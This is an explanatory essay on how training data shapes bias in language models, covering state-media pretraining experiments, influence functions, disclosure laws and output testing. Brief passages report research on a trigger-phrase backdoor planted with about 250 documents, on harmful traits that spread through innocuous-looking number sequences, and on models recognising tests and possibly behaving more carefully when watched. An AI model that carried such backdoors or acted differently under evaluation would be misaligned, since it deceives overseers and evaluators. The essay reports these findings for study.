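In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment. They took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and gave copies of it extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles,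 the model's answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference.

The second set of articles makes this experiment convincing. If the researchers had used only the scripted news and the web text, the difference might have come from training on any Chinese text about politics. But Waight and colleagues call the design an imperfect approximation of changing the original training mix. Text added at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same text spread through trillions of other words.

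They also found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. For documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the dataset.

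The evidence on commercial models is weaker because outsiders can't retrain them. Waight and colleagues found that the models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, asking in the country's own language also produced more favourable descriptions of governments with more control of the media. People who write in those languages may simply hold different views, but the retraining experiment makes it more plausible that state media affects the answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) has since identified state media from 136 countries in pretraining data, so any such effect is probably not limited to China.

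### Training data attribution

Interventions require a guess about which data matter. Attribution starts from an output and looks for the training examples behind it. Ideally, one would remove a single example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

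I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output of interest, and L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly those gradients change as the parameters move, averaged over the training data. The influence is high if training on z would move the parameters in a direction that also makes z′ more likely, after adjusting for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise if z were removed.

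For example, suppose a model predicts the same number every time. If it is trained on 100 numbers that average 5, and the loss is half the squared error, it will predict 5. The gradient for a number x is then 5 − x, and H is 1. The influence of a training example of 9 on a test case of 8 is (−4) × (−3) = 12, so removing the 9 should raise the loss on the 8 by 12/100, or 0.12. Retraining on the other 99 numbers actually raises it by 0.122.

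The estimate is much less reliable for language models. The formula assumes that training continued until the loss couldn't go any lower, and developers nearly always stop before that. H may also have no usable inverse. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, the standard fixes make the calculation possible, but the result is no longer quite an estimate of what would happen without the example. Even the true effect of removing one example varies with the randomness of training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

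Another problem, especially for bias, is that influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single document, while a skew is a property of a whole group of documents. If a stereotype appears in 10,000 documents, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, although removing them all might change a great deal.

H is also very large, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up about two million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Researchers therefore use approximations. The simplest leaves H out and compares compressed gradients directly. Another, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller matrices. All of these approximations still need a gradient for every training example they score. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences instead of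 their whole training sets.

The researchers had trained models with and without the relevant sentences, so they knew roughly which sentences the method should find. They checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. The best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". The best results for the other three grammatical patterns ranged from 30% to 51%, and for facts the best was 35% or less. A keyword search found sentences with "himself" and similar words perfectly, but it did no better than the best influence method on anything else.

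Many of the misses were still related to the output. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked most influential for facts mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both parts. This fits the finding that deleting the obvious documents doesn't remove a fact.

For two of the four patterns, the method needed a deliberately wrong version of the sentence for comparison. An assessor investigating gender bias could write one by swapping the pronoun, so this needn't be an obstacle.

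Other tools look for matching text. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes a response from one of the institute's open models and finds long, unusual passages that also appear word for word in the training data. It shows the user the matching documents, usually within seconds. OLMoTrace can reveal that a model copied a false claim from a particular website. It's much less useful for explaining why a model calls nurses "she", because the relevant phrases are short and appear almost everywhere. A match also doesn't prove that the model would have answered differently without the document.

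*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. For now, attribution is probably most useful for choosing which documents to change in an intervention.

### When a model seems to amplify the skew

Models can produce outputs that are more skewed than their data, but how much more depends on which training examples one compares them with. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images of mechanics, and 40% of them show women. She asks her image generator for "a mechanic" many times, and 25% of the results show women. The model seems to have amplified the skew by 15 points. She then sorts the training images by caption:

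| Caption | Images | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the person's gender | 600 | 288 | 48% |
| Omits gender | 400 | 112 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

People often mention gender when it surprises them, and here the captions mention it for 72% of the women but only 52% of the men. Her prompt didn't mention gender, and women made up 28% of the images whose captions didn't mention it either. That leaves a gap of 3 points, which could be chance if she generated only 500 images, because the margin of error would be nearly 4 points.

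*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the gender ratios in images made by Stable Diffusion with those in LAION, its training data. At first, the model seemed to amplify the link between gender and occupation considerably. But the training captions, unlike the prompts, often stated the person's gender. After the researchers accounted for this and other differences between captions and prompts, the amplification fell drastically.

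Federico Bianchi and colleagues instead compared Stable Diffusion's output with US employment figures, and reported in 2023 that the model exaggerated the differences between occupations. This can be true even if the model reproduces its training data exactly, because the data may already exaggerate those differences.

The smaller gap changes the remedy, but not what users of the generator get. In the invented example, someone who asks for a mechanic still gets a woman only 25% of the time, though women appear in 40% of the mechanic images the developer collected. A developer who accepted the full 15-point gap might look for a fault in the training procedure, when rewriting the captions would probably do more good.

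*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared text generated by OLMo 7B with its pretraining data for 220 occupations. In the data, only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model followed the data closely but mentioned women slightly less often, which the researchers call amplification. However, this small gap could easily come from a difference in method, because they counted gendered words near job titles in the training data but counted only responses that mentioned a single gender in the model's outputs.

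Amplification does happen in some models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites a 2022 study of classifiers by Melissa Hall and colleagues, who found amplification mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the classifier was supposed to identify. A classifier that can't reliably distinguish a wrench from a whisk may rely on whether the person holding it looks like a man.

### What post-training does to bias from pretraining

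Post-training can remove a bias on one test but not on another. Thaler and colleagues found that two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B mentioned women more often than the base model did, but stereotypes about women's jobs remained. Some of the improvement may have come from the prompts, since the base model completed unfinished sentences while the other two answered questions.

Yahia and colleagues found much less change when they examined the probabilities models give to stereotyped sentences. After post-training, the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in an OLMo 2 model and 10% in a Qwen2.5 model, and fell by 9% in a Llama 3.2 model.

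They also looked inside these models by adding random noise to the representation of the word for the group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original internal signal at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. The base model's signal restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own signal did, and vice versa. This suggests that post-training left the underlying association largely intact, though a model can retain an association without expressing it when someone asks a question. All the models in this test had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

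A study of dialect suggests that post-training can hide a prejudice. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked the models to judge the speakers. In invented criminal cases, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English. In invented murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second to death. Yet when asked about Black people directly, the models trained with human feedback mostly described them positively. That training had reduced open prejudice but not covert prejudice.

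The 19 newer models Törnberg tested also penalised African American English, while slightly favouring people with Black names. If Törnberg is right that developers overcorrected, post-training reversed the bias against Black names but left the bias against African American English in place. Post-training can also add new biases, as OpenAI's accidental reward for goblins did.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped post-training datasets between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The models' biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the post-training data. These biases were reasoning errors, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, so the result may not hold for social stereotypes.

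Bias measured after pretraining is often a poor predictor of bias in the finished product. In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues reduced the bias in a pretrained model before training it further to classify occupations and toxic comments. This made little difference to the bias of the final classifiers, which depended much more on the data used for the later training. Earlier tests by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had also suggested that bias in word embeddings doesn't reliably predict bias in the systems that use them.

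These results seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues, who found that partisan training affected later classifiers, and with newer evidence that pretraining bias persists. Part of the explanation may be how much the later training covers the task. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled comments can learn most of what it needs from the labels, but a chatbot asked a question unlike anything in its post-training has little except pretraining to rely on. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias in the pretraining data will reach users, or that post-training will remove it.

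### When results from small models carry over to large ones

Nearly all of these interventions used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their results are most likely to hold in larger models if the effect appears in the same direction at several model sizes and concerns something that small models can already do. Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun experiment meets these conditions fairly well. It reduced bias in both OLMo 2 models, although the smaller one was more biased to begin with and improved more. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely than its size to hold in larger models.

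Yahia and colleagues also found that bias appeared early and then levelled off in models of 1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but they did not test larger models.

Small experiments can rank datasets well. In 2025, Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on the 25 data mixes that Yahia and colleagues later examined. In about 80% of pairs, the mix that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. But they compared general ability, where the differences between mixes can be large. Bias scores often differ by only a few points, so a ranking based on them would probably be less reliable.

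Some behaviour changes with model size. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed African American English better and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. A developer who had tested only small models would have underestimated the covert prejudice. Attribution results also change with size. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most influential examples for larger models had more abstract similarities to the output, so a small model is a poor guide to which documents matter for a large one.

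Researchers who scale an experiment down also have to decide whether to keep each group's percentage of the data or its number of documents constant. The percentage is the natural choice, but sometimes the number matters more. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A small experiment that matched the largest model's percentage would have used about a dozen documents and might have found no effect. An ordinary skew is spread over far more text than a planted trigger, so percentages may be the better guide for it, but a developer worried about a rare and distinctive kind of document should test both.

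## What a data assessment can and cannot show for a general-purpose model

A data assessment works best when the assessor knows what the model is for and can examine all of its training data. The developer of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can foresee only some of its uses, and outsiders can see hardly any of the data. There are several arguments that assessing such a dataset can't show much about how the model will behave, some much stronger than others.

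### Open-ended use and the missing reference population

Suppose 2% of a model's training text is in Swahili. A firm that uses the model to review American contracts needs no Swahili at all, while a school in Tanzania needs a great deal. The developer could try to average over all the uses:

reference share = Σ (share of total use) × (share of Swahili that would suit that use).

If 95% of use needs no Swahili and the ideal mix for the other 5% would be 80% Swahili, the average ideal share is 4%, and the dataset has half that. But the developer doesn't know these percentages when she trains the model, and they will change as people find new uses for it. Also, neither the law firm nor the school would have chosen a mix with 4% Swahili.

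This is a good objection, but it applies to some biases much more than others. Whether a model can write Swahili depends largely on how much Swahili it was trained on, and in a large model extra English text probably does little damage. The assessor can therefore check whether there is enough Swahili without a reference population, for example by training small models on increasing amounts and seeing where their scores level off.

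She does need one for the model's defaults. If someone asks for a story about a nurse and doesn't mention the nurse's sex, the model has to choose, and the frequencies in its training data push it toward one sex. Someone has to decide whether the model should match the nurses of one country, match the nurses of the world or write male and female nurses equally often, and no amount of text about nurses can settle that. Developers can probably handle such choices better in post-training, where they can set different defaults for different countries, than by rebalancing trillions of words.

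A partial solution is to list the likely uses and give each its own reference. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework to these models and, under Map 1.1, asks developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses". Screening job applicants and answering medical questions would surely be on any list. The list won't cover uses that nobody foresaw, but checking the twenty most important ones still tells a developer a lot.

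### Whether bias means anything without a task

SP 1270 ties any claim of bias to a particular task. A mathematical result that Schwartz and colleagues mention supports this view: except in special cases, no model can satisfy certain measures of fairness at the same time. For example, suppose a model flags loan applicants it expects to default. (The figures are invented.)

| | Flagged, would default | Flagged, would repay | Not flagged, would default | Not flagged, would repay |
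|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | 100 | 400 |

In both groups, 80% of flagged applicants would default, compared with 20% of the rest, so a flag means the same thing in each. But among people who would have repaid, the model flags 20% in A and only 5% in B. As long as the groups default at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, the bank can't make all of these figures equal across the groups.

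A bank that sets interest rates mainly needs a flag to indicate the same risk of default for everyone. A regulator who worries about creditworthy people losing loans would care more about how often the model flags people who would have repaid. A general-purpose model might be used in either setting, or neither, so an assessor can't choose the right measure in advance.

Schwartz and colleagues also urge caution about "off-label" use, meaning use for tasks or in settings the system wasn't designed for. This advice is hard to apply to a model that its developer sells for almost any task.

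Still, some faults do damage in nearly every task, so the claim that bias can be identified only relative to a task seems too strong. A model that can't read Chichewa will fail Chichewa speakers whether they want a recipe or legal advice, and the models Törnberg tested marked down African American English on several quite different judgements. An assessor can report such faults without naming a task, but would need one to say how serious they are.

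NIST's preferred baseline for harm, the situation without any AI, is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers in English and mediocre ones in Swahili. A Swahili-speaking pupil with no other tutor may be better off with mediocre answers than with none, so by this baseline nobody is harmed, even though the gap between English and Swahili speakers has grown. But NIST also points out that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for every group, and so end up worse off than without it. Whether the pupil ends up better or worse off depends on her alternatives and on how much she trusts the answers, and the training data doesn't record either.

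### Datasets too large to check

SP 1270 warned in 2022 that language-model datasets were too large to label properly, which is a problem because most fairness measures need labels. In 2024, NIST added that the data may be too large for humans to vet. At one minute per page, reading the 30.9 billion pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 would take about 250,000 people a year of full-time work.

For most purposes, nobody needs to read every document, because random samples work well for common features and software can do the labelling. Finding out how often the labels are wrong, and for which groups of people, is now the harder task. Rare material is also still a serious problem, since a sample could easily miss something like the 250 planted documents in Souly's experiment.

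The number of possible comparisons is a stronger reason than the number of pages to doubt that an assessment can be complete. Twenty groups, a hundred languages and fifty tasks make 100,000 combinations. To estimate a proportion in each to within 5 percentage points, an assessor needs about 400 labelled examples per combination, or 40 million in total. Labelling one example a minute would take one person more than 300 years of full-time work. Testing each combination at the usual 5% significance level would then produce about 5,000 false positives even if there were no real differences.

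No assessor could check every combination of topic and language, but she doesn't have to, because many gaps share a cause. If she finds that a language detector removes bilingual pages, that may explain shortfalls in dozens of languages. She can also start with the combinations where a mistake would do the most harm, such as medical questions in widely spoken languages. But she can't honestly describe the dataset as free of bias after checking fifty combinations.

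### What outsiders can see in 2026

For everyone outside the company, a more basic problem is the lack of disclosure. NIST noted in 2024 that most developers did not disclose their specific data sources, which made risks harder to estimate. By some measures, disclosure has since got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored developers on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

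Part of the fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although anyone can download their models.

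A model can therefore be downloadable without its training data being open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Some developers have published their training data, including those behind the Allen Institute's OLMo models and the Swiss model Apertus. Researchers can study these models properly, but they can only guess how far the results apply to the commercial models that most people use.

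Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. One, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content on an official template. As late as March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, could find no such summaries from the leading developers. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rule, and many summaries have appeared since.

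The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries from A+ to F. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 that the lab has found and another 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. The grades for a few well-known models are:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
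| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These are grades for the summaries, not the data. A company could get an A+ for a frank description of a badly skewed dataset.

Even a complete summary would be of limited use for measuring skew. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text. The template does require large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by size of content. An outsider could use that list to estimate, for example, how much of the news came from left-leaning outlets. But the list wouldn't show how much weight the developer gave each source in training, and the template doesn't require any figures for demographic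 groups.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve items, such as the sources of the data, how the developer cleaned them and whether they include synthetic data. None of the twelve concerns bias. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

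Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that OpenAI's disclosure under the law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. That description would fit almost any large chatbot. Orr adds that these statements don't let readers compare how datasets might affect different populations, and that more detail about the contents wouldn't explain why the developer chose them. For instance, nobody outside the companies knows how their web crawlers prioritise pages.

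*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares both laws to nutrition labels on food, but the disclosures are less useful than food labels. A label that lists salt is useful because doctors know roughly what salt does to people, whereas nobody can predict very much about a model's behaviour from a list of its data sources. The summaries might still help a researcher decide which experiments to run.

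### The EU's duty to examine data for bias

The AI Act is much stricter about systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and take account of where and in what setting people will use the system.

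This duty avoids the problem of the missing reference population because a high-risk system has an intended purpose. The developer of a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal, for example, knows roughly whom the data should represent.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

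Once the rules apply, many high-risk systems will probably run on general-purpose models. A company that builds a hiring tool on GPT-6 Astra can examine its own examples and test data, but it can't examine OpenAI's web text. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including their methods for detecting identifiable biases where applicable. This documentation would be more useful to an assessor than the public summary, but she has no right to see it. It is also unclear how much regulators will expect the hiring company to find out about OpenAI's data.

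### When harmless-looking data change behaviour

Even with full access to the training data, some of its effects are nearly impossible to see in the data itself. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

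Neither the researchers nor the classifiers they tried could detect the trait in the numbers. A preference for owls is harmless, but a tendency to give harmful answers also spread this way.

The researchers have a mathematical explanation. Suppose two models start with identical parameters, and a little training shifts the first model's parameters by d. Its output for any given input then changes by about Jd, where J lists how much the output changes with each parameter. If the second model learns to copy that output, and the loss is half the squared error, its first training step is in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the first model's shift is

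dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The second model therefore moves toward the first, or at least not away from it, regardless of what the input was about. If the models had started with different parameters, their Js would differ and the overlap could be negative. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments fit it, since traits mostly failed to spread between models with different starting points.

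In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's model could have learned anything visible in those answers, but it probably didn't pick up hidden traits from them, because it didn't start from OpenAI's parameters. Hidden traits are a greater concern when a company trains a new version of a model on an older version's output and both started from the same base model. NIST asks developers to measure the proportion of synthetic data. Developers should also record which model wrote it, because they can't identify the model by reading the data.

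Narrow training data can also have broad effects. In another 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code, written without any warning to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the requests in the training data so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. An assessor who read only the code in the two datasets, and not the requests, would have found the same flaws in both.

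In a later experiment, closer to ordinary bias, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give birds their 19th-century names. The model then sometimes behaved as if it were living in that century, even in conversations about other subjects. For example, it named the telegraph as a major recent invention. An assessor using NIST's checklist would probably have found no problem in the training data worse than outdated bird names.

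Screening the data more carefully is not enough, because the number sequences in the owl experiment passed a strict filter and still shifted the model's behaviour.

These experiments are strong evidence that a clean inspection doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model, but they don't show that such effects are common in practice. Cloud's and Betley's teams trained models on datasets made entirely of the unusual material, while in pretraining it would be mixed with trillions of other words. The effects can also be reversible. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour in a model like the one trained on insecure code. In every case, the researchers found the change by asking the model questions.

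### What an assessment can still do

The arguments so far apply mostly to using an assessment to certify that a general-purpose model is unbiased, and much less to using one to find particular faults. If a dataset has only 546 documents in a language with millions of speakers, the developer can expect poor results in that language. She can collect more text before starting an expensive training run, without having to decide what share of the dataset would be ideal.

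An assessment can also explain a failure that someone has already noticed. OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins by auditing the datasets behind one reward, because it knew what to look for. Searching a dataset for the cause of a known problem is far easier than searching for every possible problem, but the developer still has to change the data and retrain the model to confirm the cause.

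Assessments work even better on the smaller datasets that companies add to a general-purpose model. These datasets usually have a defined use, which gives assessors a reference to compare them with. The validation field in NIST's 2026 draft would also clearly apply to them. A fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples is small enough for people to read in full. Doing so will catch most wrong or one-sided answers, though the insecure code and the bird names show that it isn't a complete safeguard.

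Many systems also use retrieval, which means that the software looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Strictly speaking these aren't training data, but they can be skewed in the same ways and are much easier to test. Suppose a city council has a chatbot that answers questions about housing from 2,000 of its own documents. An assessor could check it like this:

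1. Collect 300 real questions in English and 300 in Somali.
2. Ask housing staff which document answers each question.
3. Count how often that document is among the five that the software retrieves. Say it is for 276 of the English questions (92%) and 195 of the Somali ones (65%).
4. Translate the most important documents into Somali and run the same questions again.

The last step is a proper experiment on the effect of the data and needs no retraining. The test can't detect bias that the model adds when it writes the answer, so the assessor would still have to read some answers.

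Barrett and colleagues sensibly suggest that each company take on the tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than others. The model's developer would then examine the pretraining data, and the council would examine its own documents. The council's checks cannot replace the developer's, because a bias in the model that the developer misses can affect thousands of such systems at once.

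### Testing what the model does

Output testing avoids many of these difficulties. It needs no access to the training data, and it measures what people get from the model, including the effects of post-training. It is usually the only practical option for an outsider who wants to know whether a commercial chatbot treats groups differently.

Testing can't cover every use either. If a model passes all 300 of an assessor's tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and would fail 10,000 times a day across a million similar conversations. The 300 tests would also cover only one kind of question in one language.

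A test may also fail to measure what its name suggests. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four widely used stereotype benchmarks and found many flawed items, including pairs of sentences that didn't express a recognisable stereotype or that differed in more than the group mentioned. SP 1270 described free-form answers as a further challenge. For example, a model may rank two sentences fairly and still write biased letters of recommendation.

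Small details of a test can change its result. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models choose which job applicants to interview. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a rule to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. An employer who relied on the simple tests would have adopted a discriminatory tool.

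One possible reason is that the simple prompts looked like a test. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can often recognise one. They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and newer models are presumably better. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the test will understate its bias. Karvonen and Marks's result doesn't prove that this happened, because the added details may have changed the decision for other reasons. But the result is a good reason to build tests from real requests.

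Developers can also choose which results to publish, which can affect how capable a model looks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, which it had fixed in advance, the model was closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It scored 90% on a public science benchmark, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

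These benchmarks measure ability, and the private test may have been harder for DeepSeek's model. But published bias benchmarks have the same weakness. Their questions can end up in training data, and a company can leave out the ones its model does badly on.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI had already tested an earlier generation of DeepSeek's models for political bias. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this result came from politically sensitive questions.

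This is useful evidence that the models' answers differ, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often a user would get such an answer. It would be four whether the rates were 1% and 4% or 20% and 80%. A test built around one government's narratives also can't show that DeepSeek's models are more politically biased overall, only that they repeat more of those narratives, since American models may have slants that the questions don't test for. NIST's announcement isn't neutral either, since in it the Commerce Secretary declares that "American AI dominates".

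The language of the questions also affects the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) tested another Chinese model with a larger set of questions. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem.

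CAISI tested outputs and did not examine the training data, so its results can't show where the narratives came from. State media in the pretraining text is a plausible source, because Waight and colleagues produced a similar shift by training Llama 2 on such articles. DeepSeek may also have trained its models to give approved answers during post-training, or filtered out critical text beforehand. DeepSeek has released some of its models as they were before post-training, so outsiders could put the same questions to both versions. If the earlier version already gave the approved answers, post-training couldn't be the main cause. Outsiders would still need DeepSeek's data to identify the documents responsible.
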